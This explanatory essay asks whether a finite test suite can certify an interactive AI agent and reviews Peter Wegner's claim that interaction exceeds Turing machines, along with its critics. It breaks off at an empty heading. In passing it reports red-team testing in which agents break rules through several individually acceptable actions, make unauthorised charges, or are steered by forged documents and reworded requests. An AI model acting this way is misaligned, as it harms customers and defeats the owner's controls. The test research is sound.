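# Can a finite test suite certify an interactive AI agent? Wegner's claim about interaction and the limits of testing

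## What would it mean to certify an interactive agent by testing it?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. A language model makes the central decisions in most current agents, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers. Companies use such agents to change orders, cancel subscriptions and issue refunds. Somebody usually tests an agent before a company lets it handle money, and increasingly somebody also wants it certified.

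The British standards body BSI already sells a certificate for AI agents, the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which combines an audit with adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. In June 2026 the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced a trustmark in its public registry for companies certified against AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents.

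ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its subject as the demonstration that something fulfils its specified requirements, which are any stated needs or expectations. Gaia-X, a European data-sharing project, reprints ISO's definition of certification in its *Certification* as a third party's attestation that the requirements are fulfilled. Such an attestation carries no legal guarantee of its own, according to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. These definitions leave open how strong the demonstration has to be. This causes little trouble for steel bolts, because an engineer can pull a sample of them until they snap. Unlike an interactive agent, a bolt has no significant memory of earlier tests and does not reply to the engineer.

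### Agents and interaction histories

The simplest kind of program maps one input to one output. A currency converter given 50 dollars and an exchange rate returns a number of euros, regardless of what the previous user typed. Testing it means writing down some inputs with their correct outputs and comparing those with what the program returns.

An agent works over many turns and has memory, so its reply to the same message can vary with what came before. Its inputs also depend on its earlier outputs. If it asks a customer for an order number, the next message will probably contain one. If it refuses a request, the next message may be a complaint, or the same request reworded to better hide its purpose. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes the actions an agent controls from uncontrollable ones, which originate in its environment and change its state regardless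 of its choices. In chess, the agent controls its own moves and has to anticipate the opponent's.

The record of all this is the interaction history: the sequence of inputs and outputs exchanged between a system and its environment so far. Write *x* for inputs and *y* for outputs, and the history after *t* turns is

*h*ₜ = (*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ).

The converter's output depends only on the latest *x*, but the agent's next output can depend on the whole history *h*ₜ as well as the new input, which can itself depend on *h*ₜ. The history can also grow without limit. For this reason, Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, treat the full transcript as unbounded and begin by replacing it with something smaller.

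A tester can script the first message of a conversation, but a tenth message written in advance will often make no sense, because it should respond to something the agent has not yet written. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model to simulate a customer. This model is given a goal, some facts and a few instructions, and its messages respond to whatever the agent does.

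### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and remembers customers from one conversation to the next. The owner's one rule is that the agent must never refund any one customer more than $100 in total. Before release, the owner runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no violation.

Such a rule can't be checked one refund at a time. Suppose a customer asks for $60 in March because a lamp arrived broken, and the agent pays. In May the same customer asks for $60 because a parcel came late, and the agent pays again, perhaps replying in exactly the same words. Each refund is below $100 and has a decent reason, but the total is now $120, which breaks the rule. Somebody who read only the May conversation would find nothing wrong with it. The agent could refund a new customer $100 at once, but refunding that customer even one more cent later would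 be a violation.

So the rule sorts whole histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. That is what a specification does: it states which interaction histories are acceptable. Here the statement is short:

for every customer *c* and every turn *t*, (sum of refunds paid to *c* up to turn *t*) ≤ $100.

Computer scientists call this kind of requirement, that something bad never happens, a safety property. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a similar requirement, that an assistant never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day, and shows that one running counter per recipient and day is enough to recognise a breach. The refund cap needs only one number per customer.

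Checking whether a given history respects the cap takes a line of arithmetic, but predicting which histories the agent will produce is hard. Its behaviour may depend on anything in the history, including the customer's tone, the order of the requests, or a forged policy document pasted in forty turns earlier.

In practice, an agent can break a rule through a series of actions that are each acceptable alone. Quan and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues several compensation certificates for the same incident. They derived 551 specific rules for simulated airline, retail and telecom agents from the agents' instructions, their tools and general knowledge of the trade, then tried to get the agents to break them. The agents broke 89 of the rules with one underlying model and 121 with another. About 60% of the runs with a violation left no visible trace in the final state, so a tester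 who checked only that state would have passed them. The results also depended heavily on how the conversation went. With the first model, simulated customers exposed 6 violations when they followed a plain default script and 89 when they varied how and when they gave information, for instance by revealing an over-limit item only when asked.

The specification itself can have gaps. In another of their examples, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent does so and charges Bob's card. No single document given to that agent states that only the owner of a reservation may change it. The refund cap also leaves questions open, such as whether store credit counts as a refund and whether two accounts with the same payment card count as one customer. A certificate can cover such questions only if the specification answers them.

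### Test suites and black boxes

A test suite is a finite set of finite interactions, each with a rule for judging the result. For the refund agent, the suite is the 10,000 conversations and a script that adds up the refunds.

The number 10,000 means little unless we know how the owner set up the conversations. Quan and colleagues reset the environment, the customer and the dialogue before every run, which is good practice because it keeps one test from affecting the next. If the shop's owner did the same, no test would include both March and May. The agent could then pass 10,000 tests, each with a new customer making one modest request, without keeping any tally across conversations. The suite therefore needs customers who come back, and the owner has to decide how many times, but a real customer can always return once more than in the longest test.

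Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends pass criteria such as success on at least 95% of runs. That is sensible for a task like finding the right flight, but for a rule the agent must never break, it would allow a breach in up to one run in twenty.

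All of this is black-box testing, in which the tester judges the system only by its inputs and outputs, without inspecting its code or its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does). Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lumos* that testers of language models mostly work this way because methods that analyse the inside of a neural network do not scale to modern models, and outsiders cannot access the weights of proprietary ones. A shop that rents its model from an AI company cannot access the weights either, so at the end of testing it has only transcripts.

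### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Some of the doubts about what such transcripts can show come from the theory of computation. Its standard mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed finite program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that scans one square at a time, and it is always in one of finitely many states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* describes a version in which each square holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, the current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The tape holds the input at the start and, if the machine halts, the output at the end.

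The Church-Turing thesis holds that every function computable by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity, so a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil. Long division is an example. Much of the evidence for the thesis is that different definitions of computability all describe the same class of functions. Alonzo Church arrived at his definition independently of Turing, and other logicians later added more.

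A function in this sense takes an input and returns an output, but the refund agent's customers keep writing while it runs. In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that systems that interact with an open environment do more than any algorithm can express, so that nobody can fully specify their behaviour or prove it correct. If he is right, a certificate covering everything the refund agent might do is impossible in principle, however many conversations the owner tests.

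### Three senses of "certify"

To certify an agent is to vouch that it meets a specification. People may base this on a proof, a statistical bound, or a guarantee that depends on stated assumptions. Whether 10,000 conversations without a failure are enough depends on which of these they mean.

A proof covers every possible history, including the ones nobody has run. For the refund agent, it would be a mathematical argument, from a description of how the system works, that no sequence of customer messages of any length can push a total above $100. Ten thousand transcripts, or even ten million, would not prove this. On this reading, black-box tests alone cannot certify the agent, though a single bad transcript would disqualify it.

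A statistical bound is a claim about how often the agent fails. In the method Chaudhary and colleagues describe, a tester chooses a distribution of inputs, draws *N* of them independently, counts the *k* cases in which the system behaves as desired, and computes from *N* and *k* an interval that contains the true success rate with, say, 95% confidence. They used this method to certify that one small model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. For the refund agent, 10,000 independent conversations without a violation would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most about 3 conversations in 10,000 break the rule. That bound might satisfy an insurer, but it doesn't establish the owner's requirement that the agent never break the rule, because it is compatible with 300 violations in a million conversations.

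Under the refund rule, two conversations with the same returning customer are also not independent draws, because the second starts from the total that the first left. The natural unit to sample is a customer's entire record, and 10,000 conversations may contain far fewer than 10,000 such records.

A conditional guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, the agent meets the specification". Baheri and Wei give a worked example. They put a filter between the language model and its tools, and use logs of past runs to compute an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a task of limited length. They assume that a short list of yes-or-no facts about the situation, together with the chosen action, determines the probability of each possible next step; that harm is permanent; that the agent can always stop safely; and that the environment responds to a tool call in the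 same way whichever model issued it. They also need to know in advance which outcomes each call can have, but not how likely each one is. Under these conditions, the limit holds at a chosen confidence level for any model behind the filter, so the owner can swap models without recalculating it.

Their certificate is both statistical and conditional, and the three senses overlap. A proof about a real system assumes that the hardware works. A failure rate measured in testing carries over to real use only if real customers resemble the simulated ones. Whoever issues the certificate should say which assumptions it needs. Ray does this, using "certified" either for enforcement relative to fixed predicates that the system can check or for a risk bound under explicit statistical assumptions. Ray explicitly excludes "universal semantic safety" from the term.

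The shop's owner could get a conditional guarantee with little work. A few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment system could keep a running total of each customer's refunds and block any refund that would take it past $100. The cap would then hold in every history, whatever the model did, provided that every refund passes through that code, simultaneous requests cannot together exceed the limit, the totals survive a restart, and the shop never mistakes one customer for two. The owner could focus testing on those conditions, which are much narrower than the question of what a language model might do in conversation. The guarantee would cover only the cap, so an agent that refused every refund would still satisfy it.

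## What did Wegner claim about interaction?

Peter Wegner, a professor of computer science at Brown University, published "Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms" in *Communications of the ACM* in May 1997. He wrote many papers on the subject, and his own list of them runs from 1995 to 2008.

Wegner was already giving talks on the idea in June 1994, when Carl Hewitt of MIT answered the notice for one of them with a reply that began "Welcome to the club!" Hewitt (1994), in *SRI CSL Seminar June 13*, wrote that his research group and others had been publishing this result for two decades, starting with a 1973 paper on actors, independent programs that work by sending each other messages. Wegner answered that he had belonged to the club since the 1960s. He knew of no place where the actor papers explicitly denied the Church-Turing thesis, and he asked for quotations, but he agreed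 that Hewitt's work deserved some of the priority.

By the next year Wegner had a machine to go with the idea. Wegner (1995), in *Tutorial Notes*, added "read statements" to the Turing machine, called the result an interaction machine, and presented it as a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis. The 1997 article uses the same machine to support four claims. A reader can accept some of them and reject others, so it helps to keep them apart:

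1. Greater expressive power: a system that interacts while it computes can do things that no Turing machine can do.
2. No complete specification: nobody can write down everything that an interactive system might do.
3. No proof of correctness: nobody can prove, in general, that such a system never misbehaves.
4. A change of engineering method: engineers should specify parts of a system's behaviour, restrict how people use it, and check its results while it runs.

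### The interaction machine

In the final draft of *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, Wegner (1996) compared an algorithm to a sales contract. The customer hands over an input and receives an output, which completes the contract. He compared a software object, which is stored data plus the operations that other programs may perform on it, to a marriage contract, which has to cover whatever happens over a lifetime, "in sickness and in health".

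His example of an object is a bank account with operations for depositing, withdrawing and checking the balance. If a program checks the balance and gets $500, and someone then withdraws $200 at a cash machine, the same request will return $300. The answer depends on a hidden state that other people can change without going through the program. Wegner concluded that the operations of an object are not algorithms, because they do not control the state they share. Similarly, whether the refund agent may pay a customer $60 depends on what it paid that customer in March.

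Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, drew this distinction a little differently. They wrote that a single database query is algorithmic. It takes the stored contents and the query as input and produces the new contents and an answer. They used "interactive" for the service that a system provides over time, in sessions with one or more users.

An ordinary Turing machine has its whole input on the tape when it starts. An interaction machine is a Turing machine with added input and output actions that let it exchange messages with an environment during the computation. It may have one stream of input or several. The environment may control only what input arrives, or also when it arrives. Wegner thought that control over timing gave an adversary more power.

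Wegner gave two reasons why no Turing machine can reproduce what an interaction machine does. One, which he called informal, is that a Turing machine cannot handle the passage of time or anything that happens while it is computing.

Wegner called his other argument formal evidence. Suppose somebody tries to turn the interaction machine back into an ordinary Turing machine by writing all its input on the tape in advance, as a finite sequence *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. An adversary can wait until the machine has read all of it, then send one more message, *x*ₙ₊₁. A longer tape doesn't help, because the adversary can always add another message. The adversary can be anyone, hostile or not, whose next message the machine does not control, such as the shop's customer who comes back once more than in the longest test. In a more technical companion paper, *Interactive foundations of computing* (1998),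 Wegner called the claim "surprisingly easy to prove", again because no finite initial string can express the interaction.

Goldin and Wegner later illustrated the point with a car that has to drive itself home from work. If the car had to receive all its input before setting off, it would need a map of every pothole and grain of sand, a precise forecast of the wind, and the future movements of every pedestrian and driver near the route. They argued that assuming anyone could compute people's actions in advance amounts to fatalism. A car with a camera can make the drive because it takes in each fact when it becomes relevant. A recording of the road usually couldn't replace the live camera, because the camera's view depends on how the car has steered so far. A tester who scripts the tenth message of a conversation in advance has the same problem, because what the tester should say depends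 on the agent's earlier replies.

Wegner accepted the Church-Turing thesis as a statement about algorithms but rejected the broader belief that algorithms capture everything computers do. He saw precedents for his position in earlier work, including Turing's own 1939 description of machines that can consult an "oracle" for answers that no ordinary Turing machine can compute. He also cited Robin Milner on concurrent processes, and Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli on programs such as operating systems, which are meant to run indefinitely.

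His collaborator Dina Goldin later made a narrower claim in her contribution to *The Role of Agent Interaction in Models of Computing* (Wegner, Arbab and colleagues, 2005). She held that the original thesis is true but concerns only the computation of functions, and that it is a mistake to read it as a statement about all computing. Her model, the persistent Turing machine, keeps its working memory from one input to the next. *Why Church's thesis still holds* (Prasse and Rittgen, 1998) and *Are there new models of computation?* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007) disputed Wegner's case against Turing machines. Wegner maintained his case and, with Eberbach and Burgin, offered a new proof in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, using a possibly infinite chain of simple machines that pass strings to one another.

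### An echo, a chess novice and an ant

Wegner's most extreme example is a machine that reads a message, sends the same message out, and starts again. He called this an interactive identity machine, and claimed that even this machine has richer behaviour than any Turing machine, because it can mimic any Turing machine and any input stream from the environment. It outputs prime numbers when connected to a computer that is listing them, and a novel when connected to a novelist at a keyboard. He compared this to judo, which uses the opponent's weight, and to managers who delegate work without understanding its technical details.

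The chess example works the same way. A novice plays two masters at once, taking Black against Anna and White against Boris. Anna opens by moving her king's pawn two squares. The novice makes that move against Boris, waits for his reply, and plays it against Anna. If the novice keeps this up, Anna and Boris are in effect playing each other. If either master wins, the novice loses to that master and beats the other. If they draw, the novice draws both games. Either way the novice scores one point out of two, which is presumably what Wegner meant by winning "half the games".

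Wegner did not mention the colours, but they matter because a novice with White on both boards would have to invent an opening move. In *Semantics of Interaction* (2013), the novice plays White on one board and Black on the other. Logicians call the trick the copy-cat strategy, and according to *Information, Processes and Games* (2016), two players conspired to try it on the grandmaster Alexander Alekhine in the 1920s.

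Wegner considered the game from Anna's side. She can't see Boris, so she sees only an opponent who plays like a master. Wegner compared this to von Kempelen's chess-playing machine, which won its games because a human player was hiding inside. If Anna were testing the novice, she would be measuring Boris's strength. If a beginner replaced Boris, the novice would play like a beginner while using the same method.

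He took the last of these examples from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, who described an ant finding its way home across a beach. The ant is presumably simple, but its path is irregular because it keeps turning to get around obstacles. Simon thought the complexity of the path mostly reflected the complexity of the beach. Wegner went further and said that no algorithm can describe the set of all possible beaches, so no algorithm can describe how ants behave on them.

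In each case the machine, the novice or the ant follows a simple rule, and the variety comes from outside. Anyone can state exactly how the echo machine's output depends on its input, but nobody can say in advance what it will output, because somebody else chooses the input. When Wegner wrote about a system's behaviour, he meant its whole interaction history, including the environment's contribution. He admitted that a system that gets this sort of power from its environment is "entirely dependent on external resources", while a clever algorithm is not.

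He also distinguished interaction from parallel and distributed computation, which often accompany it. Parallel computation does several things at once, and distributed computation does them in several places. In his view, neither takes a system beyond algorithms if all the input is there at the start. A thousand processors working through a fixed set of data would therefore count as algorithmic, unlike the echo machine.

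### From endless input to the limits of proof

Wegner's argument about specification borrows from mathematical logic. A logic has axioms and rules for deriving further statements, called theorems. It is sound if all its theorems are true of the thing it describes, and complete if every truth about that thing is a theorem. If the logic has finitely many axioms and rules, a computer can list its theorems by checking all possible proofs in order of length. So if such a logic is both sound and complete, a computer can list all the truths about the thing it describes. Kurt Gödel showed that no computer can list all the truths of integer arithmetic, so no sound logic with finitely many axioms and rules can be complete for it.

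Wegner argued that interactive systems have the same problem. He modelled input that keeps arriving as an infinite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. Suppose that a customer can send only two messages, *a* and *b*. The finite sequences of messages are easy to list:

*a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb*, *aaa*, …

Every finite sequence turns up sooner or later. Infinite sequences are different. Suppose somebody claims to have listed them all, as *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. Build a new sequence *d* by this rule:

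the *n*th message of *d* is *b* if the *n*th message of *s*ₙ is *a*, and *a* if it is *b*.

Then *d* differs from *s*₁ in the first message, from *s*₂ in the second, and from each *s*ₙ in the *n*th, so *d* is an infinite sequence of messages that is not on the list. The same construction works for any other list, so no list can contain all the infinite sequences. This is Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century diagonal argument. Wegner took its result as known, so he could say that his own proof was simpler than Gödel's and needed no diagonal construction.

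Each infinite input stream gives the echo machine a different history, so nobody can list all its possible histories either. Goldin and Wegner connected this to logic by counting every distinct observation of a system as one of its properties. An interactive system then has too many properties to list, but the theorems of a logic can all be listed. Some true properties must therefore lack a theorem, so no sound and complete logic can capture the system. In Wegner's terms, its complete behaviour is unspecifiable.

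Wegner then wrote that computer scientists had assumed that proving a program correct was always possible in principle and only required more effort and better theorem provers. He concluded that proving correctness is "not merely hard but impossible" for interactive systems, and that researchers who try to prove programs correct would have to change their goals.

Wegner spent only one sentence on this last step, from the lack of a complete description to the lack of a proof. He then qualified it by distinguishing two kinds of correctness. Type-1 correctness means that correct behaviour exists, and he thought people could prove it in many cases. Type-2 correctness means that incorrect behaviour does not exist, and he thought proving it was "generally impossible".

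One transcript in which the refund agent gives a customer $60 back for a broken lamp is enough to establish that it can do so. Successful tests like this are direct evidence of type-1 correctness. The refund cap, like any other safety property, requires type-2 correctness, so the shop's owner has to rule out a violation in every possible history to establish that the agent never breaks the cap.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Wegner also wrote that people can still prove programs correct "under carefully qualified conditions". The code that blocks refunds above the cap seems to fit that description, since its guarantee is conditional.

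Wegner expected tools that look for errors to be imperfect. In his sense, a tool is sound if everything it reports is a real error, and complete if it reports every real error. Insisting on soundness means discarding useful kinds of warning because they are sometimes wrong, while insisting on completeness produces many false alarms. Practical tools compromise, so they miss some errors and report some that aren't there. Goldin and Wegner made the same point about testing, writing that a tester "can never be sure of having found all the bugs". They based this on an analogy with physics, where scientists never describe an object completely, and did not derive it as a theorem.

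### Interfaces, harnesses and checks

Wegner thought engineers could work with partial specifications, as physicists do. Physicists' equations cover only the few quantities that matter for a prediction, and the predictions are still good. He wanted computer science to become an empirical science in the same way, and wrote that giving up complete specification "requires a psychological adjustment" but makes partial specification respectable. He compared an interactive system to an elephant that nobody can specify completely, and suggested specifying a part of it, such as its trunk, or one behavior, such as how it eats peanuts.

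For software, the parts to specify are interfaces, by which Wegner meant the different ways people use a system. An airline reservation system has separate interfaces for travel agents, passengers, desk staff, flight attendants and accountants. The designers write down what each kind of user should be able to do, and Wegner held that the system meets its requirements if it supports these uses. This is a modest standard, since he added that correct behaviour in any one use is not guaranteed and that a normal use may fail when the system is overloaded. A certificate based on this standard would show that the system supports the listed uses, but would give little information about anything else.

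He called such descriptions harnesses, because a harness both restrains a horse and puts it to work. A closed harness shuts out every other source of input, so the system and harness together form a closed system whose behaviour is algorithmic. An open harness lets other events in. When the shop's owner tests the refund agent against a programmed customer, with a fixed database and no other connections, the harness is nearly closed. In the shop itself, staff edit the records and customers forward emails from strangers, so the harness is open.

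Removing a constraint can also make a predictable system unpredictable. Wegner's examples were a car engine that has lost a spark plug and an animal with settled habits in an unfamiliar place. He thought an open system can usually do far more than any single interface requires. If so, testing one interface thoroughly would leave much of the system's possible behaviour unexamined.

Because neither proofs nor specifications would cover everything, Wegner wanted systems to check their results during operation. Drivers do this without thinking, by watching the road and correcting the steering. In an aeroplane, where mistakes can do serious harm, instruments or programs have to do the checking. Wegner expected such checks to become increasingly important as a "supplement to off-line testing and verification", so he was not proposing to end testing before release.

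### What he said about AI agents

The article is about software in general. Most of its examples are things like bank accounts and reservation systems, and AI is one of several fields the theory was meant to unify. Wegner saw AI moving from programs that reason by logic towards agents that interact with their surroundings, just as software engineering was moving from procedures to objects. The 1995 tutorial's section on AI covers intelligent agents and planning in a changing world. *Models and Paradigms of Interaction* offers interaction machines as a precise framework for "agent-oriented AI models".

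Wegner's discussion of the Turing test comes closest to describing today's agents. In that test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers alone. Wegner thought Turing had assumed a closed-book exam, with the machine cut off from outside help. Adding a fixed set of textbooks would change little, because the body of knowledge would be larger but still closed. Access to email and the World Wide Web would change the exam completely, because the machine could consult experts while it answered, usually without the questioner knowing. A language model gets outside help in the same way when it searches the web or asks a colleague for approval in the middle of a task. A tester who reads only its answers, like Anna at her chessboard, may be judging someone else's work.

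In the opening paragraph of his draft, Wegner contrasted algorithms, which he called memoryless, with interactive systems that can "learn from and adapt to experience". But his argument that interactive systems are more powerful does not depend on learning or memory, since he applied it to the echo machine, which has neither. If the argument is sound, it applies both to an agent whose weights never change and to one that learns from every customer.

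## Can interactive systems do more than Turing machines?

An interactive program may receive messages forever, but whenever it has to reply, it has received only finitely many. Most answers to Wegner's first claim, that interactive systems can do things no Turing machine can, rest on this observation.

### A function of the history so far

Take a deterministic program, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and suppose it finishes each reply before reading the next message. Its reply at turn *t* is then

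*y*ₜ = *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

for some function *F*. To compute *F*, start a fresh copy of the program, give it *x*₁, then *x*₂, and so on up to *x*ₜ, and keep only the last reply. A Turing machine with the *t* messages on its tape can do all of this and then halt. So *F* is an ordinary computable function from finite sequences to replies, which is the kind of thing the Church-Turing thesis is about. The program's own earlier replies needn't be among the inputs, because the copy produces them again along the way.

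For Wegner's echo machine, with *a* and *b* as the only possible messages, the function begins like this:

*F*(*a*) = *a*, *F*(*b*) = *b*, *F*(*aa*) = *a*, *F*(*ab*) = *b*, *F*(*ba*) = *a*, *F*(*bb*) = *b*, …

The echo machine's rule, *F*, is to return the last message. A Turing machine can follow it by moving to the end of the written part of its tape and copying the last symbol. If the adversary waits until the machine has read *n* messages and then sends another, the right reply is *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₊₁), and the same Turing machine computes it from a slightly longer tape. The adversary proves that no single finite tape can hold every message the echo machine might receive, but computing the replies doesn't require such a tape, just as an adding machine doesn't need a list of all possible sums.

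The infinite streams of messages are uncountable, and the echo machine responds differently to each. But its first *t* replies depend only on the first *t* messages, and with two possible messages there are only 2ᵗ possible sequences of that length. Every history the machine has to answer is finite, so it appears somewhere on the list *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab* and so on, and one short rule covers every case.

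A counting argument works against Wegner. Every interactive program is a finite text, so all such programs can be put on a list. Cantor's argument shows that no list can contain every function from histories to replies, so most of these functions have no interactive program. One of these would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this in every case. If an interactive program could do it in reply to a message, its *F* could too, which is impossible because *F* is computable.

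Memory makes no difference to the argument. Wegner held that an operation such as checking a bank balance is not an algorithm, because its answer depends on a hidden state. That is fair as a remark about the operation alone, but the account as a whole has a perfectly good function:

*F*(deposit 500, check) = 500

*F*(deposit 500, check, withdraw 200, check) = 300

The history must include everyone's deposits and withdrawals, not only those of the program that checks the balance. For the code that enforces the refund cap, *F*($60) is "pay" and *F*($60, $60) is "refuse".

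In *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, Boker and Dershowitz (2022) model an interactive system as one function, applied in every round to the new message and whatever the previous round left behind. They regard the claim that interactive systems can do more than Turing machines as "syntactic", like saying that Turing machines cannot compute functions of numbers because they work on strings of symbols.

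With a language model's random choice of words, one history can lead to several replies. The remedy is to count the random numbers *r* as further inputs:

*y*ₜ = *F*(*x*₁, *r*₁, *x*₂, *r*₂, …, *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

The history can also include the passage of time. A computer gets the time from a clock, and "a millisecond has passed and nothing has arrived" can be a message like any other. A program can then withdraw an offer after a thousand such ticks. This answers Wegner's informal argument that a Turing machine cannot handle the passage of time. It does not make the machine fast enough to steer a car around a bend, but the Church-Turing thesis is not about speed.

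A defender could reply that a delay is a real number with infinitely many digits, and that a machine might somehow use all of them. Cockshott and Michaelson answered a similar proposal, for machines that store real numbers exactly. They calculated that quantum mechanics limits a number stored as the position of a one-kilogram slider on a one-metre scale to about 70 binary digits. Each further digit requires four times the mass.

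Prasse and Rittgen rejected Wegner's claim in 1998. They observed that his definition of computability differs markedly from the one that Church, Turing and others had established. Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, quotes their conclusion that "interaction machines cannot compute non-recursive functions, so Church's thesis still holds". Recursive functions are the functions that Turing machines can compute.

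### Recording, replaying and restarting

Cockshott and Michaelson gave two constructions that reduce interactive machines to Turing machines. The first uses the teletypes of Turing's day, which could punch keystrokes onto paper tape and read them back. Suppose people teach a computer by typing to it throughout its working life, while the teletype records every key they press. If someone then feeds the tape to an identical computer with the same starting program, the second computer will go through the same states and print the same outputs. Like a Turing machine, it has all its input on a tape before it starts. Cockshott and Michaelson add that engineers have widely used this as a practical way of testing.

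Goldin and Wegner had anticipated something like this when they argued that a recorded video could not replace the camera on a self-driving car. Both arguments are right because they are about different things. The replay works when the second machine is identical to the first, because it makes the same moves and the recorded inputs stay correct. If the software steers a little differently, the video soon shows a road that the car is no longer on. The replay proves that a Turing machine can work out the replies once it has the inputs, but it doesn't provide a way to obtain those inputs before the drive.

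The shop's owner would see the same difference. A recorded refund conversation will replay exactly if the model, the random numbers and the data from every tool are unchanged, so the owner can use it to find out why something went wrong. If the model is different, the recording is no better than a script written in advance.

Wegner had his own way of explaining the gap between live and recorded input, which a former visitor to his department, posting as Macneil, passed on in an online discussion in 2006. A lawyer who can ask a witness twenty questions, choosing each in the light of the previous answers, will learn more than one who has to write down all twenty beforehand. This is surely true. But suppose the witness answers only yes or no. A lawyer who wants to prepare for every possible turn of the conversation needs one opening question, two possible second questions, four possible third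 questions, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 questions.

Preparing the whole tree of questions takes a lot of work, but a Turing machine can store it and follow it. Choosing each question based on the answers so far works better than using a fixed list of twenty, but the choice is still a function from the history to the next question.

Cockshott and Michaelson's other construction deals with Goldin's persistent Turing machines. They start with an ordinary machine that has separate tapes for input, output and notes. It reads a request, works on it, prints an answer followed by an end marker, and enters its halt state. They then redirect every instruction that leads to the halt state to the start state. After printing an answer, the machine goes back and reads more input, with its notes still on the notes tape.

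Suppose the original machine reads a customer's refund request, adds the amount to the total in its notes, and prints "refuse" if the total has passed $100 and "pay" if it hasn't. In the altered machine, the first request for $60 leaves 60 on the tape of notes. A second request for $60 brings the total to 120, and the machine refuses. Cockshott and Michaelson conclude that persistent Turing machines are just Turing machine programs that don't terminate.

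Goldin and Wegner could fairly object that an ordinary Turing machine starts with its whole input on the tape, whereas here someone keeps writing on the input tape while the machine runs. The construction doesn't remove that difference, but it shows that the machine needs no parts beyond the usual states, tapes and instructions.

Turing apparently didn't think an interactive machine needed new parts either. The machine in his 1950 test receives typed questions and prints answers, so it is interactive in Wegner's sense, but Cockshott and Michaelson point out that Turing described it as an ordinary digital computer.

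### Toasters and hair dryers

In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson, a complexity theorist, mocks the claim that interaction refutes the Church-Turing thesis. He imagines spending a decade arguing that the thesis fails because Turing machines can't toast bread, and proposing a revolutionary new model that accepts bread as input. He answers that a Turing machine can make toast if it is connected to a toaster, and can hold a conversation if connected to a communication device. He adds that theorists have never had trouble studying interaction, and that interactive proofs and cryptographic protocols had been among their main subjects for two decades.

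Interaction does seem to add power in interactive proofs. A checker with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be lying. By asking unpredictable questions, the checker can verify answers to problems that it probably couldn't solve alone. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that the problems that can be checked this way are exactly the ones a Turing machine can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. So interaction can help a checker with limited time, but only with problems that a Turing machine could already solve.

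Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied on his blog to a 2006 article by Wegner and Goldin. In *Principles of Problem Solving* (Fortnow, 2006), he admits that the original one-tape Turing machine does not model interaction, random-access memory, multiple processors or quantum computers. But it can simulate the computing that all of these do. Fortnow takes the thesis to mean only that a Turing machine could compute whatever gets computed, not to explain how computation happens.

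In the comments under the post, Goldin noted that some critics called her work with Wegner wrong and others called it trivial, and asked how it could be both. An anonymous commenter replied that the claim is true but trivial if it means that a Turing machine cannot dry hair, and wrong, or at least unproven, if it means that a hair dryer can compute more than a Turing machine. This distinction is a good one because "do more" can mean either taking part in more kinds of activity or computing more functions, and the argument about finite histories rules out only the second.

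The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students who had assessed Wegner's article, is more constructive. It finds "a Good Idea here" that Wegner argues for badly. A claim that one class of machines is strictly more powerful than another requires formal definitions of both and a proof, and the article has neither. This complaint fits the 1997 article better than the later work. Goldin told Fortnow's readers that a 2004 paper she wrote with Scott Smolka and Paul Attie defines persistent Turing machines formally and proves results about them.

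The Edinburgh critic's other main objection is harder to answer. Wegner thought that interaction went beyond algorithms and that concurrency did not, but the same two programs exchanging the same messages can be described as either. If we describe both programs, we have a concurrent system, which an algorithm can model. If we describe only one and call the other its environment, we have an interaction machine.

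Suppose the shop's owner tests the refund agent against a simulated customer, with both programs running on one computer that is connected to nothing else. The computer is a closed system, so one Turing machine can produce the entire conversation. The agent described on its own is an interaction machine, which Wegner claims is more powerful than a Turing machine. But leaving the customer out of the description can't give the agent new abilities.

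Wegner knew that closing off a system could make it algorithmic, and he treated this as an untidy but real property of interaction. It is reasonable for a system's openness to depend on where one draws its boundary, but it would be strange for its computing power to depend on that too.

### The strong thesis

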